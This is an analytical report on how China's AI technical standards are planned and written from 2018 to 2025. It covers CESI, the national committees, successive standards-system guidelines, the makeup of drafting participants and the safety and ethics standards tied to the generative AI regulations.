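# CESI and China's National AI Standards System, 2018–2025

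## Who writes China's AI standards

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a public research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Since 2018 it has run much of China's work on technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). It leads the body that plans these standards and provides the secretariat of the committee that drafts many of them. The ministries and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), not CESI, approve the standards. SAC is the state body that approves national standards and the committees that write them.

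A standard is a set of technical requirements that many producers or users are meant to share. It may define a term, set the format in which two programs exchange data, or specify a method for measuring how fast a server trains a model.

### Types of standard and their legal force

China's legislature revised the Standardization Law in November 2017, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. In the English version of LexisNexis' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017), Article 2 provides for national, industry, local, group and corporate standards. Three of these types matter for AI: national standards, which SAC approves; industry standards (here called sector standards), which a ministry approves for its own sector; and group standards, which an association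 issues for anyone who wishes to use them.

Unlike sector and local standards, national standards can be mandatory. Companies must follow a mandatory standard, while the state "encourages" them to adopt a recommended one. A national standard's prefix shows its force: GB for mandatory, GB/T for recommended, and GB/Z for a guiding technical document, the least forceful type.

Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's general rules on national standards, *国家标准管理办法* (2022), a technical requirement must become a mandatory standard if it protects health, life, property, national security or the environment, or if it meets the basic needs of economic and social management. The last criterion can be read broadly. Under the agency's separate rules for mandatory standards, *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), each one must have a designated department that supervises it and can act against violations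 under existing laws or regulations.

A recommended standard has no such enforcer of its own, but it can still bind in practice. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) compared China's policy-oriented standards to a form of regulation. Auditors can check a company against these standards even where they are not formally binding, and the standards often supply detail that a higher-level law leaves out, so a company that wants to show it obeys the law has good reason to follow them. The comparison referred to the dozens of standards on cybersecurity and the digital economy that the government had issued in the previous two years. For AI, the argument holds where a regulator relies on the standard. It is much weaker for a standard such as a protocol for exchanging data between knowledge graphs, which has no obvious law behind it.

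Several group standards seem to have served as trial versions of national ones, even though they look like the weakest type of standard. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) lists a specification for evaluating deep learning algorithms that the China Electronics Standardization Association issued in 2018. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45225-2025, followed in 2025. Performance tests for AI servers became a group standard in 2021 and a national one in 2025, and a common interface for accelerator chips became a group standard in 2023 and a national one in 2025.

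### From proposal to publication

The 2022 rules set out the stages for making a national standard: proposal, project approval, drafting, consultation, technical review, notification abroad, numbering, and approval for publication. For a mandatory standard, the ministry in charge of the field proposes the project, organises the drafting, collects comments and runs the technical review. The standardization department of the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the project, notifies other countries and assigns the number. The State Council then approves the text or authorises another body to do so.

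For a recommended standard, a ministry, an association or a company proposes a project, and SAC decides whether to accept it. The technical committee for the field then drafts the text, circulates it for comment and reviews it, and SAC numbers and publishes the result. Two lawyers, 李 and 常, compared these rules with the 1990 version in *《国家标准管理办法》修订的解读* and found that the old text named only the standardization department as a participant, while the new one adds ministries, industry associations, technical committees and local authorities.

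The national standard on the technical framework of knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) took about three years to develop. Its project number, 20192137-T-469, starts with the year the project began, and the T means "recommended". In April 2020 CESI listed it among four AI standards under development (Zhao, 2020). A working group on knowledge graphs oversaw the project until the standard was published as GB/T 42131-2022.

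Working groups spend much of that time arguing over drafts. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), by a project that posts a European standardization expert in China, describes three days of meetings in July 2025, the last two reserved for working groups to discuss their drafts. Experts on embodied intelligence, AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot, still had doubts about the scope and basic definitions of their drafts. Another group could not agree on the titles of its standards or on whether to include certain technical specifications. Guiding documents, labelled GB/Z, take less time. Fifteen technical committees were working jointly on three of these about AI models for industry, and they planned to finish within nine months even though participants wanted changes to the drafts' names, key terms and structure.

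### CESI and the General Group

CESI is also known as MIIT's Fourth Electronics Research Institute. The translation of its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) describes CESI as a think tank subordinate to the ministry. Ding and colleagues called it the main player in Chinese standards for information and communications technology. That position made it an obvious candidate when the government turned to AI standards.

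The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 aimed for China to lead in a range of AI fields by 2030. One of its goals for 2020 was an initial set of AI technology standards. Ding and colleagues counted 24 uses of the word "standards" in the plan, compared with 26 of "policy". In December 2017, MIIT issued a three-year action plan that included a first version of an AI standards system. A standards system is an official classification of the standards that a field has or needs.

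SAC then created two bodies, the National AI Standardization General Group (the "General Group", also translated as the "Overall Group" or "General Working Group") and an Expert Advisory Group. *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019), a machine-translated repost of a 21st Century Business Herald story, dates their creation to 18 January 2018. The translators' note to CESI's 2021 white paper confirms only the year.

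The same story gives the original line-up. Zhao Bo, the head of CESI, led the General Group. His deputies came from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beihang University, a research institute for instrumentation, and a company whose name the translation garbles, probably the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering headed the Expert Advisory Group. The composition has been fairly stable. Wu Wenjun of Beihang, a deputy head in 2018, still held that post at a committee meeting in December 2023, according to SESEC's *Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 for AI* (2024). The head of CESI, by then Yang Xudong, presented the General Group's work report in July 2025.

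The General Group has three tasks, as SESEC lists them:

- It plans the national AI standards system and the policies that go with it.
- It coordinates which committee takes on which technical content.
- It sets up a mechanism for converting basic standards into standards for particular industries.

The Expert Advisory Group advises on strategy and policy and assesses where the technology is heading.

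CESI does much of the planning itself. In its 2021 white paper, CESI said it leads the AI standards system and relies on the General Group to bring in companies, universities, research institutes and users. Soon after the founding, CESI set up working groups on the design of the system, open source and social ethics, according to Inside Privacy's *China's Framework of AI Standards Moves Ahead*. More than 30 organisations contributed to the 2018 white paper, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Ding and colleagues noted that most of the drafters came from the private sector and that there were no major civil society groups of the kind that led similar discussions in the United States.

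### China's SC 42

For its first two years, the General Group had no dedicated AI committee to assign work to. TC28, the national committee for information technology, handled most AI topics through its existing units. Its user interface subcommittee covered speech interaction, its biometrics subcommittee covered face recognition, and its working groups on big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things did related work.

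SAC approved an AI subcommittee of TC28 on 18 March 2020, according to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025). The subcommittee is formally SAC/TC28/SC42, but is called China's SC 42 here to distinguish it from its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. CESI provides its secretariat. Its remit covers national standards on AI foundations, technologies, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications. Zhao expected that TC28 might then redistribute the older AI work. TC28 seems to have done so only in part, since CESI's 2021 white paper still lists speech interaction, biometrics and augmented reality under the older subcommittees.

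China's SC 42 held its first plenary on 6 August 2020. It had 48 members, including CESI, Peking University, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and Alibaba Cloud (Zhu 2020, *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'*). On the same day it formed a Basic Standards Working Group, which writes standards on management systems and on the terminology everyone else uses, and handles the link to the international committee. According to SESEC, CESI leads the group, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. CESI also runs SC 42's secretariat.

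By July 2025 the subcommittee had 62 expert members and 602 member enterprises. SESEC's report on that month's plenary gives the number of working groups as 27, while a shorter SESEC notice on the same meeting gives it as 17. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because CESI's slides for the meeting name more than 25 groups. Twelve of the groups date from 2024, and ten of those deal with industrial applications. The older technical groups work on subjects such as large models, the interfaces between chips and software, and trustworthiness, which includes methods for evaluating algorithms and assessing how well an organisation manages risk. Newer groups cover steel, ports, mining and finance.

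### MIIT/TC1 and CAICT

Another MIIT institute with an interest in AI standards, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), hosts the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association founded in 2017 under the guidance of four government bodies. Inside Privacy described the alliance early on as a parallel track to CESI's work, with about 200 members. It had 1,102 by November 2024, according to SESEC's *Standardization in AIIA* (2024).

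CAICT's position became much stronger at the end of that year, when MIIT created its own AI technical committee, MIIT/TC1. The committee writes sector standards and is the first of its kind that the ministry has set up, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). MIIT's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, placed the secretariat at CAICT and set a very broad scope, from terminology, testing and datasets to large models and their operation. Under safety governance, it listed risk identification, data security, information security and the ethics of science and technology.

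MIIT/TC1 has 41 members, including senior staff of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). The members approved a charter and drafting procedures at the inaugural meeting on 27 December 2024, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. CESI became a vice-chair unit, but CAICT runs the committee's daily business. A year later the committee had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, according to SESEC.

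### Where the mandates overlap

In its July 2025 slides CESI sets out which committee works on what:

| Subject | Committees |
|---|---|
| Machine learning, computer vision, speech, multimodal models, embodied AI, agents | TC28 and MIIT/TC1 |
| Compilers, communication libraries, inference engines, fit between software and hardware | TC28 |
| Chip performance | TC599 (integrated circuits) |
| Chip clusters and computing centres | TC28 |
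| Datasets and training data formats | TC609 (data) |
| Trustworthiness and management | TC28 |
| Security of generative AI, content identification | TC260 (cybersecurity) |
| Models for particular industries | TC28 with the committees for finance, steel, coal and others |

The first row is the contested one because it covers most of what people now mean by AI. TC28, through China's SC 42, is supposed to write national standards and MIIT/TC1 is supposed to write sector standards, but the division is blurred. The embodied intelligence group of China's SC 42 is also drafting sector standards, including one on data collection, and MIIT/TC1 finished a sector standard on benchmark tests for embodied intelligence at the end of 2025. Both committees also work on the evaluation of large models. Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba have people in both committees and may end up discussing much the same test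 twice.

The table also makes the other boundaries look firmer than they are. SESEC reported that SAC announced the data committee in May 2024 and told it to mirror bodies including the data working group of the international SC 42. China's SC 42 mirrors the whole international committee, and its trustworthiness group has a draft on trustworthy datasets. MIIT/TC1's founding plan covers governance topics that the table assigns to TC28 and TC260.

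The General Group's second task is to sort out such claims. It can propose that one committee lead on a subject and that another wait or join in, and it can write that division into the national plans. But none of its three tasks includes the power to approve or reject a standard or close a committee's project. According to CESI's slides, the group's role in harmonising technical content is for national standards. MIIT approves sector standards on its own authority, and nothing in the group's remit would stop the ministry from issuing one on a subject the group had assigned elsewhere.

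CESI leads the General Group, but it is also the secretariat of one of the two committees that overlap most and holds only a vice-chair's seat in the other, so CAICT has little reason to regard it as neutral. SESEC expects "increasingly dynamic interaction" between the two committees, and possibly competition. CESI and CAICT both answer to MIIT, so a serious dispute between them would probably go to the ministry, whatever the General Group had decided.

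## How four planning documents divided the field, 2018–2024

A standards system sorts standards by topic, which helps committees find gaps. In the 2020 scheme, each class has a letter and each topic within it has a second letter, so class D covers general-purpose technologies and code DB covers knowledge graphs. In an appendix to its 2021 white paper, CESI listed existing and planned standards under these codes and marked each one as issued, in review, under study or still to be developed. Biometric recognition had more than twenty issued standards, while brain-inspired computing and quantum computing had codes but no standards at all.

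A standard marked "to be developed" is one that nobody has yet proposed. CESI wrote that the system should provide a basis for national projects over the next two years and steer companies towards the key ones. It also warned against reading the system as a forecast, because the market might soon need standards that nobody had foreseen.

The catalogue also helps keep committees' work from overlapping. CESI (2018) noted that several technical committees were already working on AI, each within its own field, with unclear boundaries and no joint planning. Some neighbouring fields, such as robots, smart manufacturing and connected vehicles, had their own standards systems. From these, CESI's 2021 white paper included only the parts closely tied to AI, and otherwise relied on the existing guidelines.

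The class letters changed with each new scheme, but much of the content stayed in place:

| Content | 2018 white paper | 2020 guidelines and 2021 white paper | 2024 guidelines (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, architecture, testing | A | A | A |
| Data, chips, computing, software platforms | B | B and C | B |
| AI technologies | C | D (general-purpose) and E (specific fields) | C |
| Products and services | D | F | D |
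| Manufacturing | Part of E | Part of G | E |
| Other industries | E | G | F |
| Safety/security, ethics, governance | F | H | G |

### The 2018 white paper

CESI compiled the first white paper with 29 other institutions and published it in January 2018. Ding and colleagues attribute it to SAC, whose Second Industrial Department guided the work together with MIIT's Science and Technology Department. Despite that guidance, the paper is a research institute's proposal and has no legal force. CESI called it only an "initial link" between AI technology, industry and standardization, and expected to keep revising it.

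CESI mainly argued that China could take the lead in AI standards if it moved fast, but might otherwise lose the chance. AI standardization was in its infancy everywhere, so China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line". The argument applied only to standards, since CESI conceded in the same paper that China trailed developed countries in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. Even for standards, the start was not level in every field, since by CESI's own count the international committee on biometrics had already published 121 standards.

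The white paper ends its description of the system with a table of standards that China urgently needed. Ding and colleagues counted 23, but the table has 31 rows. Row 23 is the last on the table's second page, so they may have overlooked the third page.

More than half of the rows, 17, belong to the class for key technologies. Eight of these cover speech, including a guide for evaluating smart speakers. Another six rows cover platforms, chips and edge computing, which means processing data close to where a device collects it. Three cover basics such as terminology, and only one covers safety/security. CESI chose to start with what was most urgent and most mature. This may explain why so many rows cover speech, since the national committee for information technology had already issued several speech standards.

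One of the 31 items was a common way to represent and compress neural networks. Large companies were building their own deep learning frameworks, the software used to build and train models, and CESI worried that users would find it hard to move their data from one framework to another. A shared format would make this easier. Although the item was labelled "urgent", it advanced slowly, and in July 2021 CESI still listed its first part as under study.

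### The 2020 guidelines

Two and a half years after the white paper, the scheme became government policy. SAC issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) jointly with MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. The agencies finished the text on 27 July 2020 and posted it on 9 August.

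The guidelines do not require companies to do anything. They have influence because SAC and MIIT have power over national and sector standards, so a proposal that matches a listed priority probably has a better chance of approval. The guidelines also cover group standards, over which the agencies have less control.

The number of classes rose from six in 2018 to eight in 2020, mostly because the agencies split two of the old ones. In 2018, Class B combined chips and AI platforms with supporting technologies such as big data and cloud computing. The 2020 scheme put the supporting technologies in B and gave chips, system software and development frameworks a separate class, C. It divided the old technology class into general-purpose technologies (D) and technologies for particular fields (E), such as speech and computer vision. Class D also gained several topics that had no code in 2018, including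 knowledge graphs, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing.

The agencies aimed to settle the overall design and complete "pre-research" on more than 20 key standards by 2021. By 2023 they wanted an initial standards system focused on data, algorithms, systems and services, and a platform for testing and verifying standards. They also named ten priority fields, including manufacturing, finance, healthcare and justice.

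These targets are loose. Pre-research comes before drafting, so the agencies could meet the 2021 target without publishing any standards, and the 2023 target has no number. The list of ten fields does not quite match the catalogue, because elder care is on the list but has no code among the 16 industries in class G.

The guidelines give priorities for every class, with the most detail on language and speech, where the agencies listed individual functions such as identifying dialects, transcribing speech and reducing words to their stems. The industry priorities vary much more in detail. The agencies wanted a uniform format for court trial data and standards for analysing it, while for energy they were still asking for basic concepts and definitions.

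### The 2021 white paper

CESI's second white paper, published in July 2021 under the guidance of the General Group and China's SC 42, has the same legal standing as the first, which is none. It kept the eight classes of the 2020 guidelines and added the inventory of standards, 215 in all, along with a list of ten that CESI wanted to draft, test and pilot in the near future:

- adapting deep learning frameworks to different hardware
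- sharing AI processors among several tasks through virtualization
- testing the performance of AI servers
- assessing the risks of AI products
- specifying machine learning systems
- managing a platform's computing resources
- grading the maturity of AI service providers
- labelling data for machine learning
- protecting privacy in machine learning
- representing and compressing neural networks

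Unlike the urgent list of 2018, this one has no speech item and puts computing first. Four of its ten items are about hardware or the management of computing power. The first is a planned standard for connecting frameworks to chips. A framework has to work with chips from many makers, and CESI complained that the chips' instruction sets had no uniform standard. The new standard would define interfaces where the framework manages devices and where it calls the basic mathematical operations that a chip performs. It would also measure how well each combination of framework and chip installs, trains and stays stable. CESI said this would help domestic software and hardware work together.

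CESI called for "de facto standards", specifications that become standard because most of the market uses them, and described them as the "assassin's mace" (a Chinese expression for a decisive weapon) of industrial competition. It did not expect official approval alone to make its standards successful, so it planned to promote them through training, testing, product certification, open-source communities and large infrastructure projects. It named three information technology schemes as models, including CMMI, an American method for grading how well an organisation manages its processes.

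The white paper also contains good evidence of how hard this would be. Baidu and Huawei had their own deep learning frameworks, but CESI acknowledged that the American TensorFlow and PyTorch still dominated. It also described ONNX, which Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon released in 2017 as an open format for moving models between frameworks. Huawei was among the hardware makers that supported it. Chinese companies therefore already had a working format, and certification alone would not give them a reason to switch to a Chinese standard for representing neural networks.

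### The 2024 guidelines in draft and final form

The most recent scheme is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with CAC, the planning agency and SAC. It is dated 5 June and went online on 2 July. Like the 2020 guidelines, it is a policy document that guides the choice of standards but does not bind companies. MIIT has replaced SAC as the first of the issuers, and the science ministry is no longer one of them. The English translators had found no newer edition by October 2025.

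The guidelines set three numerical targets for 2026:

- more than 50 new national and sector standards
- more than 1,000 companies taking part in publicising, applying and promoting standards
- participation in at least 20 international standards

Only the first target counts finished Chinese standards. A company could help meet the second by training its staff, even if it changed none of its products. The third counts participation, so a standard led by another country would qualify if Chinese experts helped draft it.

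MIIT's Science and Technology Department had published a draft in January, five months before the final text. MIIT's draft *Guidelines* (2024) included a fourth target, that at least 60% of planned projects on general-purpose key technologies and on developing applications should produce standards. The final text drops the percentage but keeps the general aim of linking standards more closely to innovation. None of the three remaining targets measures how often such projects lead to a standard.

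The largest addition is a new class E for "new-style industrialization", the government's term for upgrading industry with advanced technology. In the draft, smart manufacturing was one of 13 industry topics. The final text gives it eight codes. Five cover research and design, pilot testing, production, marketing, and operations management, and the other three cover raw materials, consumer goods and equipment. In raw materials, for example, the ministries want standards for connecting large models to production-line data.

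The draft's separate entry for smart homes, which covered standards for connecting household devices, disappeared at the same stage. The new code for consumer goods covers demand forecasting and personalised products instead.

The draft also said that the General Group would guide companies and research institutes in building the system. The final text does not name the group and calls more generally for better "technical organizations". MIIT set up its own committee, MIIT/TC1, that December, but the guidelines do not mention a plan to do so, so the change of wording is weak evidence that the ministry had already decided to create a committee.

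### What entered and what left after 2020

The codes make it possible to follow individual topics from one scheme to the next:

| Topic | 2020 guidelines | January 2024 draft | Final 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | None | CC | CC |
| AI agents | None | CI | CI |
| Embodied AI | None | CL | CL |
| Manufacturing | GA | EA | Class E |
| Smart homes | GJ | EB | None |
| Public security | GM | None | None |
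| Courts | GO | None | None |
| Brain-inspired computing | DC | None | None |
| Quantum computing | DD | None | None |

MIIT and its partners explained the additions in general terms, saying that new technologies, "as represented by large models", were developing fast and that the standards system urgently needed to catch up. For large models, they planned standards on technical requirements, evaluation, service maturity and the assessment of generated content. For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, the topics included breaking a task into parts, working with people and reaching agreement among several agents. The embodied AI topics included navigation, simulation and learning behaviour without direct instruction.

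The new codes overlap with the old ones. Language models appear under large models, natural language processing and intelligent speech. A test for a voice assistant built on a language model could therefore go under any of the three, and its code would not determine which working group should write it.

Neither the draft nor the final text explains the removals. The January 2024 draft already omitted public security, courts, gaming, business and government services, so they were not removed to make room for the new industrial class, which appeared only in the final version. The draft also added scientific computing to the list of industries, along with culture and tourism.

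Under the 2024 guidelines, China can still write standards for technology that police or courts use. The public security entry in the SAC guidelines covered video analysis, the integration of biometric recognition, and platforms for monitoring and early warning. The 2024 guidelines still have codes for computer vision and biometric recognition, and a face recognition standard written under either could serve a police system as well as a phone. They no longer have a dedicated place for complete police platforms or for the format of court data, though a committee could still propose either under "other" industry applications.

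The removal of the codes for brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and pattern recognition is easier to explain, since CESI's 2021 inventory had found no standards under any of them. But a lack of standards can equally be a reason to start work, and the 2020 guidelines had listed priorities for all three.

### Who took part in the drafting

Ding and colleagues criticised the absence of civil society groups from the 2018 drafting, with American bodies such as the Partnership on AI and the AI Now Institute in mind. They argued that if China gained influence over international standards, independent voices might count for less there too. The comparison is a little uneven, because the white paper was a plan for technical standards, while the American groups were mainly debating the social effects of AI. But the white paper also dealt with ethics, privacy and liability, where such groups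 would have had something to contribute.

The list of contributors supports the criticism. The 30 contributors were 21 companies, five universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a software centre in Shanghai, and CESI. None was a consumer, labour or rights organisation. Companies also supplied application cases for the paper. Han (2018) listed Alibaba's traffic system, Tencent's analysis of medical images and Kaize Technology's system for identifying crowds. All three companies were contributors.

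The 2021 list is almost twice as long, with 57 organisations, and again includes no civil society group. CAICT and another MIIT institute joined, as did Hikvision and Dahua, two large makers of surveillance cameras. Only about ten contributors, including Huawei, Tencent and Baidu, appear on both lists, so CESI replaced most of the participants without adding new kinds of organisation. The universities may have sent lawyers or ethicists, but this can't be determined from the list because the 2021 white paper names individual contributors without giving their employers or fields.

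IBM, Intel and Panasonic contributed through their Chinese subsidiaries in 2018, and IBM and Microsoft did so in 2021. CESI was evidently willing to work with foreign companies, although their share fell from three of 30 contributors to two of 57. The contributor lists do not show how much of the text each company shaped.

The 2020 and 2024 guidelines name only the agencies that issued them. MIIT invited public comments on a finished draft of the 2024 edition from 17 to 31 January, giving civil society groups two weeks to respond. The final text does not record who commented or whether their comments led to any of the later changes.

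## Which committee writes the safety and ethics standards

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of China's safety and security standards for AI. No committee has the same role for ethics. CESI, the General Group and TC260 have all published on the subject, but only one of the 21 national standards on AI safety and governance that CESI listed in July 2025 had "ethics" in its title, and it was still a proposal.

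The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), according to the translators of MIIT's 2024 guidelines. This partly explains TC260's reach, because a committee in charge of 安全 can work on accidental model failures as well as attacks on models.

### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration

TC260 dates from April 2002, according to UNIDIR's *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, an entry in the UN disarmament research institute's database. SAC formed it, but several of its senior figures have come from CAC. A CAC vice-minister presided over the first meeting of its second committee, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao* names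 Zhao Zeliang as a vice-chairman of TC260 who was also CAC's chief engineer and the head of its cybersecurity bureau. As recently as March 2026, a CAC deputy director, Wang Jingtao, was on the agenda to address the committee's plenary (SESEC, 2026).

These posts closely link CAC, which regulates generative AI services, to TC260, which writes security standards for those services. They don't prove that CAC decides what TC260 writes.

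The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) says that TC260 mirrors ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, the international subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. The international SC 42 has its own working group on trustworthiness, which studies reliability, bias and ethics, so China's split between security and trustworthiness has a rough international model.

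### What CESI's two secretariats imply

ANSI also reports that CESI hosts the secretariats of both TC260 and China's SC 42. CESI's role in China's SC 42 is well documented, but ANSI's statement is the only direct evidence for its role in TC260. Other facts are consistent with that statement. CESI is listed first among the institutions that wrote TC260's 2019 white paper, and it published the paper on its own website. According to SESEC, it also co-hosted TC260's meetings in Kunming in September 2025.

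A secretariat circulates drafts, collects comments and arranges meetings. If ANSI is right, CESI learns early what both committees are planning and can warn one that the other has started on the same subject. CESI does not necessarily control the results, because it does not approve the standards, and in TC260 it works alongside senior officials of CAC, an agency it does not answer to. Its influence is probably greater in China's SC 42, where it also leads the working group on basic standards.

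### Ethics in the 2018 white paper

CESI's first white paper has a full section on safety, ethics and privacy, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018). CESI treated safety largely as an ethical problem. Once running, an AI system makes decisions without further instructions, and its makers may not foresee the risks. Unlike nuclear technology, AI needs no expensive infrastructure, so regulators cannot easily control who builds it or how it spreads. CESI concluded that the goals people give an AI system should match the interests and morals of most humans.

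The section sets out two main principles. Under the principle of human interests, AI should ultimately benefit human welfare. As an example of a failure, CESI describes a university that trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions. If those decisions discriminated against women, the algorithm may make the bias worse. Under the principle of liability, developers should answer for the technology, and there should be a system for compensating harm from its use.

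The text places transparency and the matching of rights with responsibilities under liability. CESI valued transparency partly because nobody can assign blame for a decision without knowing how and why the system made it. Under the matching principle, companies keep proper records and accept supervision of their algorithms, and in return they may protect their core parameters as trade secrets. CESI admitted that neither business nor government had fully put this principle into practice.

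CESI argued that consent was no longer enough to protect privacy. AI can infer things that people never agreed to disclose, and data about one person can reveal facts about friends and relatives. CESI wanted laws and standards to regulate the collection and use of data directly, and it warned that government departments might misuse personal data too.

Much of this can't be settled by a technical standard. A committee can specify what a company must log, but liability for harm caused by a system has to be set by law.

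### TC260's white paper and the 2020 guidelines

TC260's working group on big data security finished the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* in October 2019. The white paper defined AI security standards as those on security, ethics and privacy protection, which gave TC260 a claim to all three subjects.

Most of the risks TC260 described are technical. Attackers can poison training data, steal a model, or craft inputs that make it give wrong answers. TC260 also covered failures that involve no attacker, such as a vision model that misreads an image because the light has changed, and algorithms that discriminate in lending or hiring. It gave "emergence", complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, as a reason people may be unable to explain what a neural network does.

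TC260 conceded that it had no official security standards for AI itself. Its existing work dealt with applications such as fingerprint and iris recognition and smart homes, and with data security in general. To fill the gap it proposed six classes of standard. Nine months later SAC and its partner agencies used the same six, in the same order, for the security half of their class H:

| Security subclass | Priorities in the 2020 guidelines |
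|---|---|
| Basic security | Terminology, reference frameworks, basic requirements |
| Data, algorithms and models | Anonymous user data, data labelling, reliability of models |
| Technology and systems | Open-source frameworks, guidelines for secure applications |
| Management and services | Supply chains, the capabilities of security providers |
| Testing and evaluation | Indicators for algorithms, systems, platforms and data |
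| Products and applications | Door locks, speakers, risk control, customer service |

The agencies almost certainly took this part of their scheme from TC260. Ethics has a single short entry, on the effects of AI services on traditional morality and the legal order. It lists healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main fields for research. The entry has no subclasses and does not mention fairness or transparency, although the guidelines' target for 2021 included preparatory research on ethics standards. Security may be more detailed simply because TC260 already had a finished scheme for it, while the ethics entry seems to have had no similar scheme to draw on.

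### The 2021 inventory

CESI's 2021 white paper lists 32 standards under security and privacy protection. SAC had already issued 24 of them, but these include standards for industrial firewalls, smart card readers and the passwords in radio-frequency tags, so the count is a poor measure of progress on AI. Only one of the 32 titles mentions AI. It belongs to a planned standard on privacy-preserving machine learning, which nobody had started to write.

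The inventory contains only one ethics entry, a model for assessing the risks of AI products, which was then under study. It was a group standard, not a national one, and only partly about ethics. CESI's outline of the model covers fairness, privacy and the right to know, but also fault tolerance and staff turnover.

### Ethics under "governance" in 2024

In the 2024 guidelines, MIIT and its partners renamed the class "safety and governance" and moved ethics into the governance half. The safety half kept most of the old subclasses and gained two topics, safety labels and content identifiers, which mark material as AI-generated. Its description no longer mentions privacy.

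On balance, the move strengthened the role of ethics in the standards. The ministries now wanted standards for ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethical review, covering the whole life of a system. These are easier to turn into requirements than the "traditional moral ethics" of 2020.

Model reliability also moved from security in 2020 to governance in 2024, alongside robustness and traceability. The move suits China's SC 42, whose remit includes trustworthiness, and removes a small part of what TC260 had claimed in 2019.

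### TC260's framework

TC260 published a broader account of AI risk on 9 September 2024, at a national cybersecurity event in Guangzhou. The committee's own English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The state news agency Xinhua used "security" where TC260 used "safety" in translating the same word, in its report *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024).

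The framework divides risks into two groups, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, and systems. Application risks arise in four domains: networks, the physical world, human cognition, and ethics. For each group, TC260 proposed technical responses and wider preventive measures. TC260 was also drafting a standards system to implement the framework, which is not itself a standard. By December 2024, the system had 43 current and planned projects on topics ranging from terminology to supply chains and AI agents.

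### Standards for generative AI services

Some of those projects support a specific regulation. In July 2023 CAC, MIIT and five other departments issued interim measures for services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. SESEC matched articles of the measures to standards, three of which had GB/T numbers by July 2025:

| Article | What providers must do | Related standard |
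|---|---|---|
| 7 | Train models on lawfully sourced data | Security of pre-training and fine-tuning data (GB/T 45652-2025) |
| 8 | Set clear rules for annotating data | Security of data annotation (GB/T 45674-2025) |
| 12 | Label generated content | Labelling of AI-generated content (GB) |
| 17 | File their algorithms, if the service can sway public opinion | Basic security requirements for services (GB/T 45654-2025) |

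The labelling standard is the only mandatory one in the table, as its GB prefix shows. The other three are recommended, but SESEC linked the one on basic security requirements to the filing that some providers must complete, so those providers have good reason to follow it.

It is hard to say how many services have followed the national standard on basic requirements. CESI counted 401 generative models on CAC's register by June 2025, but companies probably filed many of them before the standard existed, since it was still a draft out for public comment in mid-2024.

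In December 2024, SESEC thought TC260's standards for the regulation would very likely become mandatory. By July 2025, three of them had instead come out as recommended standards. SAC could still replace them with mandatory versions, but CAC may see little need if providers already follow the recommended ones.

Two sets of standards cover data annotation. SESEC listed two standards under Article 8, one on general procedures for machine learning and one on security. Only the security standard has TC260's usual "Cybersecurity technology" prefix. A company that labels data for a chatbot would need to read both.

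### The 21 standards of July 2025

In its July 2025 slides, CESI described 21 national standards on safety and governance as under development, but 11 of them were only proposals and three had already been published. The list is also incomplete, because it omits the mandatory labelling standard.

| Status in July 2025 | With the "Cybersecurity technology" prefix | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 | 0 |
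| Recommended standard with a project number | 1 | 3 |
| Guiding technical document | 1 | 2 |
| Proposed | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

TC260's three published standards are the generative AI standards in the previous table, so its lead comes from a few documents that all support one regulation. Its fourth project with a firm status is a security framework for AI computing platforms, and its guiding document covers AI applications involving minors.

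The nine proposals go well beyond generative AI. Their subjects include agents on the mobile internet, large models that run on a user's device, embodied AI, and "guardrails", which are controls on what a model may take in or produce. TC260 also proposed ways to grade AI applications by security level and to detect AI-generated content. If SAC accepts most of these, TC260 will have a security standard for nearly every new kind of AI product.

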